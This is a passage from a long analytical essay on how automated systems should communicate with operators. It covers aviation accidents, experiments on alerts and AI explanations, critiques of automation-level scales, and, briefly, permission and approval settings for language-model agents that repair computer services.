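Most cockpit displays also work only when the pilot is looking straight at them. Sarter, in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, points out that pilots must therefore take in the data one item at a time, and that such displays are poor at drawing attention to a change. If a display draws a box around each new mode for 10 seconds and the pilot looks at it every 30 seconds, the pilot has a one in three chance of seeing the box. Once the box disappears, the pilot can tell that the mode has changed only by remembering the old abbreviation.

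Processing can hide information too. Lee and Seppelt note that the electronic chart on the Royal Majesty combined several sources into one position, with no indication of how good the data were. An officer could read the position correctly without knowing it was an estimate. A circle around the ship that grew every hour would have shown the uncertainty.

Automation can also cut off information that people used to give one another. Mariners who plot positions on paper charts check each other's work, share their doubts and teach newer colleagues. If an electronic chart does the plotting, nobody has a reason to hold those conversations.

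### What each property calls for

Authority, autonomy, complexity and coupling each leave a different gap in the operator's knowledge. The machine also lacks information, and it cannot point out a conflict with a plan that it has no record of. The operator and the machine therefore need to inform each other.

A machine with authority should signal when it takes control or blocks an input, which limits it is enforcing, and how the operator can overrule it. If a pilot presses a trim switch that the autopilot has disabled, a message could read "Trim switch off: disconnect autopilot to trim." The machine, in turn, needs a sign that an override is deliberate. A driver who stamps on the accelerator during automatic braking may be trying to escape a lorry behind, or may have hit the wrong pedal. Designers can require sustained pressure or a minimum force, such as the 15 kilograms in the A300 modification.

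Operators need to know what a programmed limit prevents and what it cannot do. In June 1988, an A320 crashed during a low, slow demonstration flight in France. Olson attributes the crash to the pilot's inability to understand and override the programmed flight limits, whereas the official French investigation emphasized how low and slow the aircraft flew and how late the crew added thrust. On either account, a pilot flying near such a limit has to know that the software can prevent a stall but cannot make the aircraft climb without enough thrust.

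An autonomous machine should show its planned actions, any upcoming changes, and the old instructions it is still following. Operators can fail to notice an old setting for hours. In 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747, killing all 269 people on board. Olson writes that an error in entering navigation data may have been the cause. International investigators who later had the flight recorders concluded in 1993 that the autopilot had held a constant heading for more than five hours instead of following the programmed route, and that the crew had not noticed. A reminder could have read "Holding heading for two hours; programmed route not in use." Operators should also be able to specify how long an instruction should last. A nurse might set a pump to run "until the 6 am blood test" and then to prompt staff for a new decision.

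A complex machine should show which conditions currently matter and why it has just acted. In the altitude-capture case, when a pilot set 6,000 feet and the autopilot did not level off there, the display could have read "No level-off: new altitude is below start of capture." Degani and Heymann's method of running two diagrams together can identify which conditions such a display must show. Operators should give the meaning of an entry along with the number. If the crew at Strasbourg did intend an angle, an autopilot that required a unit with every entry could have exposed the mismatch.

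In a tightly coupled or highly interconnected system, the operator needs to know what else an action will change and, after a fault, where a symptom began. Before a pilot confirms a new runway, the computer could display "This will delete one altitude restriction." On Turkish Airlines flight 1951, the landing gear warning could have included the words "Left radio altimeter reads −8 feet." Operators also need a way to mark a data source as unreliable for every system that uses it. The captain of flight 1951 said "radio altimeter", but the autothrottle kept using its readings.

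The pairing of properties and messages in the table below is derived from the definitions and the cases, not taken from a published scheme. An asterisk marks a message that rests mainly on that derivation. The other messages address gaps that researchers or accident investigators have documented.

| Property | Machine to operator | Operator to machine |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | I have taken control or blocked your input; these are my limits; this is how to overrule me | This override is deliberate |
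| Autonomy | This is what I intend; this change is coming; I am still following this old instruction* | Follow this instruction until a stated time or event* |
| Complexity | These conditions are active; this is why I acted | This number is an angle, a rate or a dose; this is what I want to achieve* |
| Coupling | This action will also change these items; this symptom began here | Keep these items unchanged; stop using this source everywhere* |

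One message often gives information about several properties. For instance, a notice of an indirect mode change shows both that the machine has acted by itself and which rules now apply. The table lists only the content of the messages, which a sound, a colour or a movement of the controls may convey better than a sentence.

### Four failures of communication

Current machines deliver only some of these messages. Olson explains this with coordination theory, which defines coordination as the "management of dependencies" between the goals and activities of different actors. Two pilots share this work because either can ask a question or object. An autopilot can do very little of it, so the pilots have to find and resolve almost every conflict themselves, including conflicts with goals that the designers set.

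The first of the four failures Olson lists is that the machine cannot sense the operator's goals. Designers fill this gap with assumptions. In the earlier parallel-runway example, the computer deleted the altitude restriction because a change of runway often means landing in the opposite direction, which makes the stored altitudes useless. The computer has no information about which case applies and no way to get it from the operator.

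Machines also often give plenty of feedback about what they are doing but little about why. Olson cites Nagoya as an example. The captain there knew that the aircraft was in go-around mode, but the crew lacked a clear sign of how the autopilots were trying to climb. Olson is therefore not quite right that the pilots could not determine that the autopilots were trying to climb.

A machine may also fail by carrying out an ambiguous instruction without requesting confirmation. This happened before the crash near Cali, which killed 159 of the 163 people on the American Airlines Boeing 757. In Olson's account, a controller cleared the crew to fly directly to a radio beacon called Rozo. They entered "R", which their computer matched to a beacon called Romeo, near Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards Romeo while descending among mountains, and the crew took almost a minute to realise that they were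 off course.

Olson describes the turn as almost a reversal of course. Bogotá lies east-north-east of Cali, so for an aircraft heading south the turn was closer to a sharp left. It was still plainly wrong for a crew about to land, and a human navigator would probably have asked why they were turning toward Bogotá when they were supposed to be landing at Cali.

The crew's chart identified Rozo by the letter R, but the computer stored it under its full name, so asking the crew to choose from a list of beacons stored as "R" would have left out the right one. A useful query would have required the software to compare the entry with the destination and detect that the new point led away from it. That calculation is simple, but it would also produce false queries, because controllers sometimes have good reason to send an aircraft away from its destination for a few minutes.

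Finally, machines fail to signal clearly when they are near their limits. People's performance usually declines gradually, which gives their colleagues time to help, but a machine may perform well until it abruptly fails.

Olson illustrates this with China Airlines flight 006, the Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine off San Francisco in February 1985. With less thrust on one side, the aircraft tended to turn and roll. The autopilot held the wings level, but the aircraft was too high to keep its speed on three engines, and as it slowed the autopilot had to apply more and more control. The crew could not easily see how much control it was applying. When they disconnected it, the effort needed to hold the aircraft level surprised them, and the aircraft began a 30,000-foot fall.

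A human copilot could have said, "I'm running out of control." A display could give the same warning by showing how much of its available movement the autopilot is using and how fast that share is rising:

time left = unused share / rate of increase

If the autopilot is using 60% of its available control and the figure rises by 10 percentage points a minute, the crew have about four minutes to act. This estimate is rough because the rate can change. Woods recommends a similar idea, among others, for networks of people and software. He calls the remaining room for action "capacity for maneuver" and wants systems to adapt before they use it up.

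Two of these failures look easier to fix than the others. An autopilot already stores its target and how much control it is applying, so designers mainly have to display this information well. Sensing a pilot's goals or recognising a doubtful instruction is harder, because the machine needs a model of what the pilot is trying to do, and that model can be wrong.

### Signals that pilots feel or see indirectly

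Sarter and her students tested whether signals other than text on a screen would help pilots notice changes. In a 1999 experiment, she and Aaron Sklar asked 21 flight instructors to fly a desktop simulator of a modern cockpit while the automation changed modes without their command. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) describes three equal groups: one had only the usual visual display, another felt a vibration on the wrist, and the third had both.

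Pilots with only the visual display noticed 83% of the changes, while those in the two vibration groups noticed nearly all of them. For one kind of event, the vibration cut the response time from about five seconds to two, and for most others it saved about a second. The vibration helped most when the pilots were busy managing the automation, and Sarter reports that it did not make them worse at flying accurately or noticing other aircraft.

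The vibration came on the inner or outer side of the wrist to indicate which of two changes had occurred, and pilots misinterpreted only seven of 168 signals. But they sometimes missed a vibration while using that arm to work the controls, and the shaking of a real aircraft might mask it. Each group had only seven pilots, and they knew to look out for mode changes, whereas a crew at the end of a long flight may not be expecting one.

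Nikolic and Sarter (2001), in *Peripheral visual feedback*, tested signals that pilots could see in their peripheral vision. They compared the usual mode display with a more noticeable version and with a strip of light along the bottom of both monitors. Pilots detected significantly more mode changes with either new signal. The colour showed which kind of change had occurred, and pilots misidentified only one of 576.

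That figure does not count missed signals as misidentifications, and Sarter writes that pilots with the peripheral signals still missed a considerable number of changes when they were busiest. A follow-up experiment suggested one reason. People were less likely to notice a light when it appeared against moving objects of a similar colour, which most modern cockpit displays contain.

The two experiments suggest that sending an alert through a different sense can get a pilot's attention at the right moment, with little disruption to other work. This works much better for signalling that a mode has changed than for showing why, because a buzz on the wrist cannot explain a false altimeter reading.

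### Whether explanations help

Woods reports a study in which a machine's explanations did not improve operators' decisions. This is surprising if operators need to know why a machine acts. He does not name the study in his slides, but his description matches an experiment that he, Dane Morey and Mike Rayo published in 2025 and also describe in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

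In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient. They worked in four ways: without AI, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with annotations that highlighted relevant data, or with both. The researchers measured how well the ratings separated patients heading for an emergency from those who were not.

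Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. On this measure, a loss of 100% means that participants no longer distinguished emergencies from non-emergencies. If they would normally rate an emergency four points higher than a non-emergency, a loss of 120% would leave them rating it 0.8 points lower.

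Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that adding the annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. The annotations gave people a way to check the AI, but the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which had more influence. A less prominent display might have produced a different result. Most participants were students, so the study is better evidence about people in training than about experienced nurses.

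Written explanations can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An AI gave each of them ten correct predictions and two wrong ones. Some saw only the prediction and the AI's confidence in it, while others also saw an explanation from a language model or another aid. The change in their accuracy, in percentage points, was:

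| What the person saw | AI correct | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction with a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanation added 4.8 points to the gain from a correct prediction and 6.5 points to the loss from a wrong one. If these effects were the same at other levels of accuracy, the explanation would improve on the prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5)). The AI in the experiment was right 83% of the time, so the explanation helped on average. But this average gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a needless visit to the doctor.

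Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming diseases from photographs. The physicians gained most from the prediction alone and were much less vulnerable to the AI's errors. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes the lead researcher's explanation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it. This is plausible, but the two groups did different tasks, so expertise may not account for the whole difference. When the prediction was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw it before making their own judgement.

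Other medical studies show the dangers of AI explanations more consistently than the benefits. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 111 medical students, found that misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of 85 doctors and medical students reading chest X-rays, found that written explanations led people to rely too much on the AI. But the most useful aid in that study combined text with a map of the image regions that had influenced the AI, which suggests that explanations can help, depending on their form.

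These results bear only partly on what an autopilot should display. A medical explanation supports a conclusion that may be false, whereas "Vertical speed mode is active" reports a fact about the machine that a pilot needs to predict what will happen next. Reasons for an action fall in between, and they are useful when the crew can check the premises behind them. On flight 1951, "Reducing thrust to land" would have sounded sensible to a crew who wanted less thrust. "Reducing thrust because height is −8 feet" would have given them a height they could see was absurd.

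### The risk of overload

One objection to the whole table is that it requires more messages when operators are least able to deal with them. Under what Woods and Sarter call the escalation principle, people have to monitor, decide and communicate more as a situation becomes more unusual, urgent or critical. Wiener used the term "clumsy automation" for machines that add their own demands at such times and help most when the work is already easy.

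People under heavy load also narrow their attention to a few prominent signs, which Olson calls cognitive tunnelling. He cites the Eastern Air Lines aircraft that flew into the Florida Everglades in 1972. Its crew were dealing with a burned-out landing-gear light and did not notice that they were slowly descending. They might also have missed an extra line of text on another display.

Qantas flight 32 supports the objection. On 4 November 2010, an engine on the Airbus A380 broke apart after take-off from Singapore, and debris damaged many other systems. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes how the crew spent more than 90 minutes working through alerts about hydraulics, electrics, brakes, fuel and flight controls. The system often displayed instructions to repeat actions they had already taken,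 while a fuel leak put the aircraft further out of balance. Eventually the crew set the list of alerts aside and identified what still functioned, which gave them a workable plan for landing.

The crew received many messages but had poor observability, because almost every alert reported one broken part and the pilots needed to know what they could still do. If five systems each produce four alerts after one failure, and each alert takes 10 seconds to read, the crew need 200 seconds to read them all. A summary that names the common source and lists the remaining brakes, controls and usable fuel might take 30 seconds. The messages in the table can therefore replace some alerts instead of adding to them.

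Too little information can also create work. In September 2007, an American Airlines MD-82 was climbing away from St Louis when a cockpit light came on because a valve in an engine's starter had stuck open. Mosier and colleagues report that the pilots were unsure what the light meant and did not open the relevant checklist. Moments later the fire warning sounded, and the first officer seemed surprised that the valve could have caused a fire. The pilots could have read a message such as "Starter valve open: fire risk" in a second or two.

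Designers can also make it easier to decide whether a message deserves attention. Sarter describes likelihood alarms, which indicate whether a failure is possible, probable or certain. Under high workload, operators make better decisions about whether to interrupt their work with these alarms than with alarms that are only on or off. She also reviews research showing that immediate interruptions get a prompt response but cause more mistakes in the interrupted task. Letting people choose when to be interrupted protects that task, but they may put the interruption off for too long.

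Many messages can come earlier, when operators have time for them. A crew can review old altitude restrictions before a descent begins, and a nurse can learn how to overrule a pump's dose limit before a patient needs her to. For changes that depend on later events, Woods proposes "What's Next" diagrams, which show what each of several software agents will do as a situation develops. He says these exist only as custom examples so far, with no tools to build them on a large scale.

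None of this works for every emergency. Software that combines or postpones alerts ranks them by importance, and it may rank them wrongly in a situation its designers did not foresee. The alert system on the Qantas aircraft could not take the wider situation into account, and a filter with the same weakness could hide a message the crew needed. Such a filter has authority over what operators see, so they need to know that it is active and have a quick way to call up everything it has held back. The Qantas crew would have had time to do that, but the crew of flight 1951 would not, because full thrust came nine seconds after the first stall warning.

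## Why one class or one scale of automation is not enough

Automated machines differ in authority, autonomy, complexity and coupling, and each difference changes what information the operator and the machine need to exchange. A single label or rank leaves out these differences, so a designer who knows only that a system is "automated" or "level 3" does not know what its display should show or what its operator should be able to enter.

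A single scale loses information partly because it has fewer points than there are possible profiles. If designers grade each of the four properties as low, medium or high, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible profiles, and a ten-point scale must put at least nine of them on the same point. This matters only if real systems have many of these profiles and systems that share a point need different messages.

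### A longer list of differences

"Automation is not a homogenous technology," write Lee and Seppelt, whose examples range from antilock brakes that act within milliseconds to software that guides a company's strategy over years. They list six characteristics that affect how automation causes problems. Most of them overlap with the four properties:

| Lee and Seppelt's characteristic | Nearest of the four properties |
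|---|---|
| Which stage of a person's information processing the machine takes over | None, though it describes part of the scope of authority |
| Authority and autonomy | Authority and autonomy |
| Complexity and observability | Complexity (observability also depends on the person looking) |
| Time-scale and multitasking demands | Coupling, where there is little slack |
| Interdependence of people and machines | Coupling |
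| Interaction with the environment | None |

Which stage of processing is automated can matter a great deal. A ship's radar aid that marks dangerous vessels helps the officer perceive them, while one that orders a turn helps the officer decide what to do. The officer can check a mark by looking at the vessel, but needs to know the reason for the turn to check the order.

Lee and Seppelt also draw the boundary between authority and autonomy differently. They count a machine as more autonomous if it acts without the operator's knowledge or a chance to intervene, so they treat asking for consent as a matter of autonomy. In one of their examples, a radar aid highlights 5 of 40 ships, and the officer can still see the other 35. If the aid filters out those 35 instead, the officer needs to know that they exist and how to bring them back. The officer needs this information whether the filter's power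 is called authority or autonomy, but the disagreement shows that the four categories are not fully settled.

### Three scales and what they rank

The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, in a report on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not. The scale therefore began as an argument against treating automation as one class. In the version that researchers usually quote, it has ten levels:

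| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
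| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the person |

The scale mostly ranks authority over a decision, but it also ranks other things. From level 2 to level 4, the computer takes over more of the choosing. At level 5 it acts only if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it. From level 7 to level 9 it always acts by itself, and the levels differ only in how much it reports. Observability therefore affects a machine's rank only near the top of the scale. A machine that asks for approval is at level 5 whether it shows its whole proposal or puts the important number on another page, a layout that led pilots in Olson's research to miss errors.

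The scale also leaves out how long the machine runs, how many modes it has and what else its actions affect. It ranks one decision at a time, but an airliner's equipment makes many kinds of decisions.

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a scheme that partly solves this problem. It divides the work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gives each its own level of automation. An ordinary TCAS, for example, is highly automated in the first three stages, but the pilot carries out the action. On aircraft where the autopilot flies the manoeuvre, the fourth stage is highly automated too. The scheme describes the scope of the machine's authority in more detail than a single rank could, but it does not represent the link between the two aircraft's manoeuvres.

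Drivers are more likely to know the automation levels defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 0, the driver does all the sustained driving. A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system controls both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when alerted. A Level 4 system does not need the driver as a backup in those conditions, and a Level 5 system can drive wherever a person could.

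These levels mostly rank scope and define who must take over when something goes wrong. In the critique *Enough Fluff*, Kaliardos (2022), a human factors specialist at the FAA, counts three main driving functions (controlling speed, steering, and responding to objects and events), each with a normal and a fallback version. If a person or a machine can do each of these six jobs, there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to divide them, even without considering road conditions or separating decisions from actions. Many of the 64 would make no sense in a real car, but six levels cannot represent all those that would.

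The SAE scale leaves out some important systems. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that it excludes automatic emergency braking, even though such braking controls the car's speed. A car can therefore brake hard without the driver's consent and still be at Level 0.

### Two systems on the same level

Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and slows down behind other vehicles. Lane centring steers the car along the middle of its lane. Each is SAE Level 1 when used alone, and the driver can override either one, but the driver needs different information from each.

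Unlike lane centring, adaptive cruise control stores a target that the driver can forget. Suppose a driver sets the speed to 70 mph and later follows a lorry onto an exit road at 45 mph. When the lorry turns off, the car speeds up towards the stored 70 mph. The driver therefore needs to see the set speed and whether the system is holding that speed or following another vehicle.

The driver also has to know how hard the cruise control can brake. In the version Lee and Seppelt describe, the system gives up control if it would need to slow the car at more than 0.2 g, a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) towards stationary traffic 100 metres away needs an average deceleration of 30² / (2 × 100) = 4.5 metres per second squared, or about 0.46 g. At 0.2 g, it would need about 230 metres to stop. The system therefore has to warn the driver early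 enough to brake.

Lane centring depends most on whether the camera can see the lane markings. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. If the system loses the markings and the car drifts sideways at half a metre per second, it will leave the lane in 1.6 seconds. A small icon might be enough to show the cruise control's set speed, but the loss of steering needs a signal that the driver will notice at once, such as a vibration in the wheel.

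Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee tested a display for adaptive cruise control that showed the gap to the vehicle ahead, how quickly that gap was changing and how close the situation was to the system's limits. Drivers detected failures faster than with the standard display and chose better times to use the system. This display would be of little use for lane centring, which has different limits. A designer could learn this by studying the two systems, but not from the fact that both are at Level 1.

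Level 2 may also group together systems that differ in important ways. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings on partly automated cars. Some studies found that these systems left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Differences between the systems could explain the mixed findings, but so could differences in roads, drivers or methods. The findings are therefore only weak evidence against the scale.

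A fair objection is that nobody designs a display from an SAE level. SAE calls its levels descriptive, and *Modeling Human–System Interaction* says that the 1978 scale was never meant to guide design. Kaliardos notes that the FAA does not use automation categories when it approves an aircraft. Its specialists instead examine hundreds of functions in detail, including how each is automated and how it interacts with the others.

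The risk is greater where people use a scale to make rules. Several airlines once gave their pilots a rigid hierarchy of automation levels. According to an FAA working group that Jamieson and Skraaning quote, the airlines learned from experience that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots can combine the autopilot, flight director, autothrottle and flight management system in many ways. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose a combination that suited the situation. Kaliardos worries about a similar mistake with drones. An advisory committee proposed coarse levels of automation for flights beyond the operator's sight, and appeared to recommend basing the pilot's qualifications on the level. Two drones at the same level could then require the same licence even if flying them took very different skills.

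### What a scale can predict

The best defence of scales is that they let researchers compare systems and predict how people will perform with them. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested this in a meta-analysis, which combined the results of 18 experiments in which people did the same task with different degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree of automation if it took over more of the work within a stage, took over a later stage, or did both.

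For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people did. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that the measure rose with every step up in automation, −1 means that it fell with every step, and 0 means no consistent relationship. These were the averages:

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation |
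|---|---|---|
| Performance when the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness, or how well people knew what was happening | 11 | −0.29 |

People with more automation performed better and found the work somewhat easier while the machine worked, but they performed worse when it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. They found no moderate degree of automation that gave the benefits without worsening performance during failures.

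Automation seemed to do the most harm when it went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The researchers therefore advise designers to keep people who may have to take over involved in choosing and carrying out actions. This useful guidance came from a scale, but the −0.90 figure appears to rest on only two experiments, because the others on this boundary did not measure performance after a breakdown.

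The meta-analysis also shows the limits of a single rank. Suppose system A fully automates the analysis of information but leaves all decisions to a person, while system B gives a little help with both analysis and decisions. The meta-analysis had no common unit for stages and levels, so its method could not rank one system above the other by degree of automation. This did not affect the results, because none of the 18 experiments included such a comparison, but designers often have to choose between such systems.

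### The dispute over real operators

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study control rooms in nuclear plants and other industries, doubt that these results apply to complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students, and most of the tasks were laboratory exercises that a newcomer could learn in a few hours. Routine performance with more automation was better in one of those four, worse in another and no different in the other two.

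Four experiments are too few to show that the effect disappears among professionals, although the one that fits the prediction is among the most realistic, because it used airline pilots in a full flight simulator. The criticism does show that the average of all 18 experiments is weak evidence about expert operators.

The exchange began with a paper by David Kaber, an industrial engineer who had helped develop an earlier scale. As Jamieson and Skraaning relate it, Kaber accepted that predictions based on levels of automation had been imprecise, but wanted researchers to refine the levels rather than abandon them. He considered them useful to designers and saw no better replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that decades of poor predictions may mean the concept is wrong, in which case more detail would not help. They also rejected the idea that critics must have a replacement before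 anyone can abandon a theory that does not work.

Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others can answer part of Kaber's criticism.

Kaber later narrowed the role of levels of automation. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), a talk that reviewed the published responses to his paper, he matches methods to phases of design. Designers would use the original levels at the concept stage to list possible ways of dividing the work and estimate their effects, then bring in more detailed methods, including ones that examine how people and machines coordinate. This is a reasonable use of a scale, and it is compatible with the argument here because a designer at the concept stage is not yet deciding what the display should show.

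Jamieson and Skraaning later tested the lumberjack effect with professional operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). The crews used computerised procedures with different degrees of automation. With more automation, the operators were no worse at handling failures and scored higher on the study's measure of situation awareness.

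*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a 2020 reply by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, accepts that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, but argues that the nuclear experiment did not test their prediction. The fault was in the plant, where a valve failed to close, while the automated procedures kept working. An aid that works properly should help people handle a fault in something else. The experiment also did not measure routine performance. It tested situation awareness by asking operators which readings were important, not what the readings were, so an operator could score well without knowing whether a valve was open. The operators' own ratings suggested that they felt less involved when more was automated.

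The objection about the valve is convincing, because a test of the lumberjack effect has to make the automation itself fail. On flight 1951, the autothrottle acted on a false height, and a pilot in that position has a harder task than one whose automation is helping with a broken valve. Wickens and colleagues seem right to conclude that the question remains open for complex work.

If later studies confirm that more automation also makes recovery harder for professionals, designers can leave more decisions to the operator or schedule more practice. They would still have to examine the particular system to find out whether the operator is missing a message about the set speed, the reason for an action or the source of a fault.

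Another set of experiments suggests that the remedy may also depend on the kind of automation. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports tests of displays that make the automation's activity easier to see. The displays helped when individual components were automated, but the benefit did not recur in an experiment with automation that carried out procedures. That one experiment does not show that better displays are useless for such systems, but it gives designers a reason to test a display with the kind of automation they plan to use.

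### Starting from the shared work

In 2012 the US Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to stop debating definitions of levels of autonomy. The Board objected that levels draw attention to the computer and away from how it works with its operator. A system may also perform several functions at once, some with close human involvement and some with none. Bradshaw and colleagues responded to the report with an article on seven myths, one of which is that levels give a sound scientific basis for planning autonomous systems.

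Some of them favour an alternative that starts with the work. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues call it coactive design in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. Its central idea is interdependence, or how people and machines rely on one another to do a job. *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* similarly contrasts asking "who does what" with asking "how to work together".

In an interdependence analysis, designers break a job into small tasks and ask who could do each one, who could help, and what the helper would need. Suppose a remote-controlled robot has to close a valve in a damaged building. The robot can turn the valve by itself but often mistakes other round objects for it, whereas the operator can recognise the valve on camera. The robot should therefore mark its guess on the camera image, and the operator should be able to move the mark. While the robot turns the valve,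 the operator may see its hand slipping before its sensors detect the slip, so the operator also needs a live picture and a way to pause the movement. A rank such as "level 5" would show that the robot waits for approval, but not that the operator needs to be able to move the mark.

Johnson's institute used coactive design in a robotics competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its team won the simulation round in 2013 and came second in the final in 2015. This shows that engineers can use the method under pressure, but the robot's software and the operators' skill also affected the results.

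An interdependence analysis leads to specific messages more directly than the four properties do, but it takes much more work, and designers must repeat parts of it when the task or the machine changes. The four properties are more useful as a quick check at the start, for example to see whether anyone has considered what happens when a sensor shared by several systems gives a false reading.

The critics of levels are not all independent. Woods co-wrote the article on the seven myths, and much of the four-property account comes from him. The airlines' experience is therefore valuable, because they abandoned rigid levels for practical reasons.

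### The same test for the four properties

Jamieson and Skraaning criticize levels of automation for not predicting performance well, and this criticism applies at least as strongly to the four properties. Nobody has published a comparable meta-analysis of them, partly because they have no agreed measures. Neglect time measures one aspect of autonomy, and Heymann and Degani's method can show that a display hides a condition the operator needs to know about, but neither gives a general score. Two experts could reasonably disagree about whether a drug pump's complexity is medium or high.

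Designers don't need such scores for some purposes. They only have to know whether a machine can block an input to decide whether it needs to provide instructions for overruling it. The objection still applies to researchers who want to predict accidents or recovery times, because they need measures.

The properties also tend to rise together, but not always, so a single rank is not enough to describe them. As a rough check, the seven systems rated earlier form 21 pairs. In 14 pairs, one system is at least as high as the other on every property and higher on at least one, so a single scale could put them in order. One pair is tied. In the remaining six pairs, each system is higher on at least one property. Envelope protection, for instance, has more authority than the flight management system but less autonomy.

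On these rough ratings, a single rank therefore does better than its critics might expect. But it fails for more than a quarter of the pairs, and even a correct order would not identify the messages. Tall people tend to be heavier, but a tailor still has to measure both height and waist. Correlation is a good reason to use a scale for broad comparisons, but not to design a display from one.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance and an infusion pump have the same ratings for authority, autonomy, complexity and coupling, even though the first acts suddenly and the second runs for hours. Reducing these four properties to grades therefore loses information, just as using a single scale does.

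Authority, autonomy, complexity and coupling do not measure reliability, or how often the machine works correctly. Two alarms that warn of a blocked drug line could match on all four properties even if 99 out of 100 warnings from one were correct and only 10 out of 100 from the other. A nurse should act on the first alarm at once but check the line before acting on the second.

Lee and Seppelt use "calibration" to mean the match between people's trust and a machine's abilities. Trust often changes more slowly than the machine's performance, so after a bad period people may still distrust a machine that now works well. The colours and layout of a display can also affect trust, even though they have nothing to do with how well the machine works. Reliability also depends on the environment. A lane-centring system that is excellent on a dry motorway may be poor in snow, and the driver needs to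 know how well it works in the present conditions more than how well it works on average. Designers should therefore add reliability to the four properties when they decide what a machine must communicate.

The most serious weakness is the shortage of experiments that change one property and keep the others fixed. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) comes close to doing this for authority. In its partly automated condition, the computer found and identified a target, but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. In the fully automated condition, the pilot no longer made this decision. People responded faster on a separate monitoring task when the pilot kept the decision. But full automation also let the machine act without a request, so the experiment changed autonomy along with authority.

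A cleaner experiment could give every crew the same autopilot, modes and displays, and change only whether pushing on the controls overrides the autopilot. Researchers could then repeat the test with a more complex autopilot to see whether crews need different information. Testing every combination of the four properties at two settings each would require 16 conditions, or 192 crews if 12 crews flew each condition and no crew flew more than one. Testing only authority and complexity would require four conditions and 48 crews, which is expensive but possible.

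## Software agents built on language models

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it can answer questions, follow instructions and write code. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and letting it work in a loop. The model reads the task, chooses a tool, reads the result and chooses again until it completes the task, requests help or stops without finishing. An agent that observes a process and acts on it is an automated control system.

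### An agent that repairs computer services

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to find and repair faults in its computer services. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on such systems, describes a fault the agent might meet. A new release of the payment software never discards old data, so its memory fills up and payments slow down. The checkout program retries the slow payments, and the added traffic makes the delays worse. Restarting the payment service helps for a while, but only going back to the previous release removes the cause.

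The agent's authority consists of its permissions and the rules for when it needs approval. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which is sold for this kind of work, has a separate setting for each. *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes a Reader level, which lets the agent inspect a customer's services, and a Privileged level, which also lets it change them. The other setting is the run mode. In review mode, the agent proposes a restart and waits for approval, while in autonomous mode it restarts the service and reports afterwards. According to Microsoft, the agent can act only if it has both access and any approval it needs.

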